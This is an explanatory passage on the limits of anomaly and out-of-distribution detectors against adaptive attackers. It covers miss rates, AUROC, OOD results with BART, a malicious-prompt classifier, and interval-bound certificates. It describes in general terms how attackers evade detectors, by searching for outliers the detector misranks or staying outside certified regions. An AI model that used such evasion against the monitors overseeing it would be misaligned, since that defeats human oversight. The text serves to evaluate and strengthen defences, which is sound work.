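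### When an attacker chooses the input

Security is the hardest case because an attacker can choose inputs after the developer has fixed and tested the detector. An average miss rate of 1% may be acceptable for random equipment faults, but an attacker who makes 300 independent attempts at that rate has a 95% chance of getting at least one through.

An attacker also doesn't have to choose outliers at random. Suppose a detector scores 1% of outliers as more normal than any normal input and ranks all the others correctly. Its AUROC is 99%, but no threshold can catch that 1% without rejecting all the normal data. An attacker who can find these outliers can therefore evade the detector every time.

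Some positive learnability results exclude this situation by assumption. For example, Fang and colleagues require the average of the normal and outlier densities to stay between fixed limits, so outliers can't concentrate in a tiny part of the space. Uniform outliers can satisfy this condition, but an attacker who repeats one successful input violates it.

A detector's average score can hide poor performance on one type of attack. Zhou and colleagues' network intrusion detector did well on probing attacks, but its alarms were rarely correct in the test on privilege escalation. An attacker who wants extra rights on a machine has no reason to use the probing attacks that the detector ranks well. The recorded attacks also predate the detector, so nobody designed them to evade it.

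Results for language models also vary with the type of input. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* used BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The model was 96.3% accurate on normal sentence pairs. With thresholds that accepted 95% of these pairs, detectors based on the model's uncertainty missed more than 95% of pairs from the SNLI dataset and more than 92% from the QNLI dataset.

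SNLI poses the same task with different sentences, so accepting its pairs may do no harm. QNLI pairs a question with a sentence that may answer it, and BART's labels don't fit that task. Neither dataset contains attacks. Viswanathan and colleagues' classifier for malicious prompts does target attacks, but it learns from known examples. Testing it on similar prompts can't show how it will handle attacks that people devise later.

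Reporting results separately for each type of attack, including types withheld from training, is more informative than reporting an average. But even a detector that caught all 20 withheld types in a test could still miss up to about 14% of future types, at 95% confidence. That limit holds only if future types are a random sample from the same source as the tested ones, and attackers have a strong incentive to use types that are not.

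### Guarantees around tested outliers

A test checks individual points, but a developer can sometimes prove that a detector also rejects everything near them. One way to do this is to follow ranges of values through the network instead of single values:

1. Give each input value a range, such as its tested value plus or minus 0.01.
2. Calculate the lowest and highest output each unit could have. If a unit computes 2a − b, where a is between 0.4 and 0.6 and b is between 0.1 and 0.3, its output is between 0.5 and 1.1.
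3. Repeat this for every layer until the final score also has a range.
4. If the whole range is on the "outlier" side of the threshold, the detector rejects every input within the original ranges.

The resulting certificate covers all of the infinitely many inputs within the ranges, so no later search can overturn it, even an attacker's. However, the calculated ranges can be much wider than the true ones because the method ignores how the units depend on one another. The method may therefore fail to certify a region even if the detector rejects every point in it.

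Certificates cover almost none of a high-dimensional space. For a small colour image with 3,072 pixel values from 0 to 1, a certificate that allows every value to change by up to 0.01 covers at most 0.02^3,072 of the space, or about 10^(−5,219). Allowing changes of up to 0.3 raises this limit to about 10^(−681). Certifying 300 images instead of one multiplies the share covered by at most 300.

Such a tiny volume can still matter, because attackers may start from known outliers and change them slightly. Certificates can also strengthen a statistical test. If a developer certifies all of 300 random outliers from one source, the earlier calculation gives 95% confidence that the detector will reject at least about 99% of new outliers from that source, even after an attacker changes each by up to the certified amount. But an attacker who can choose the starting outlier may pick one from the remaining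 1%.

The certified distance also has to match the changes an attacker can make. Shifting a photograph by one pixel hardly changes what it shows, but it can change pixel values along sharp edges by far more than 0.01. Two network sessions can serve the same purpose but have very different packet counts. Meinke and Hein's density models guarantee a limit on confidence everywhere beyond a certain distance from the normal data, without relying on tested outliers, but an attacker can stay within that distance.
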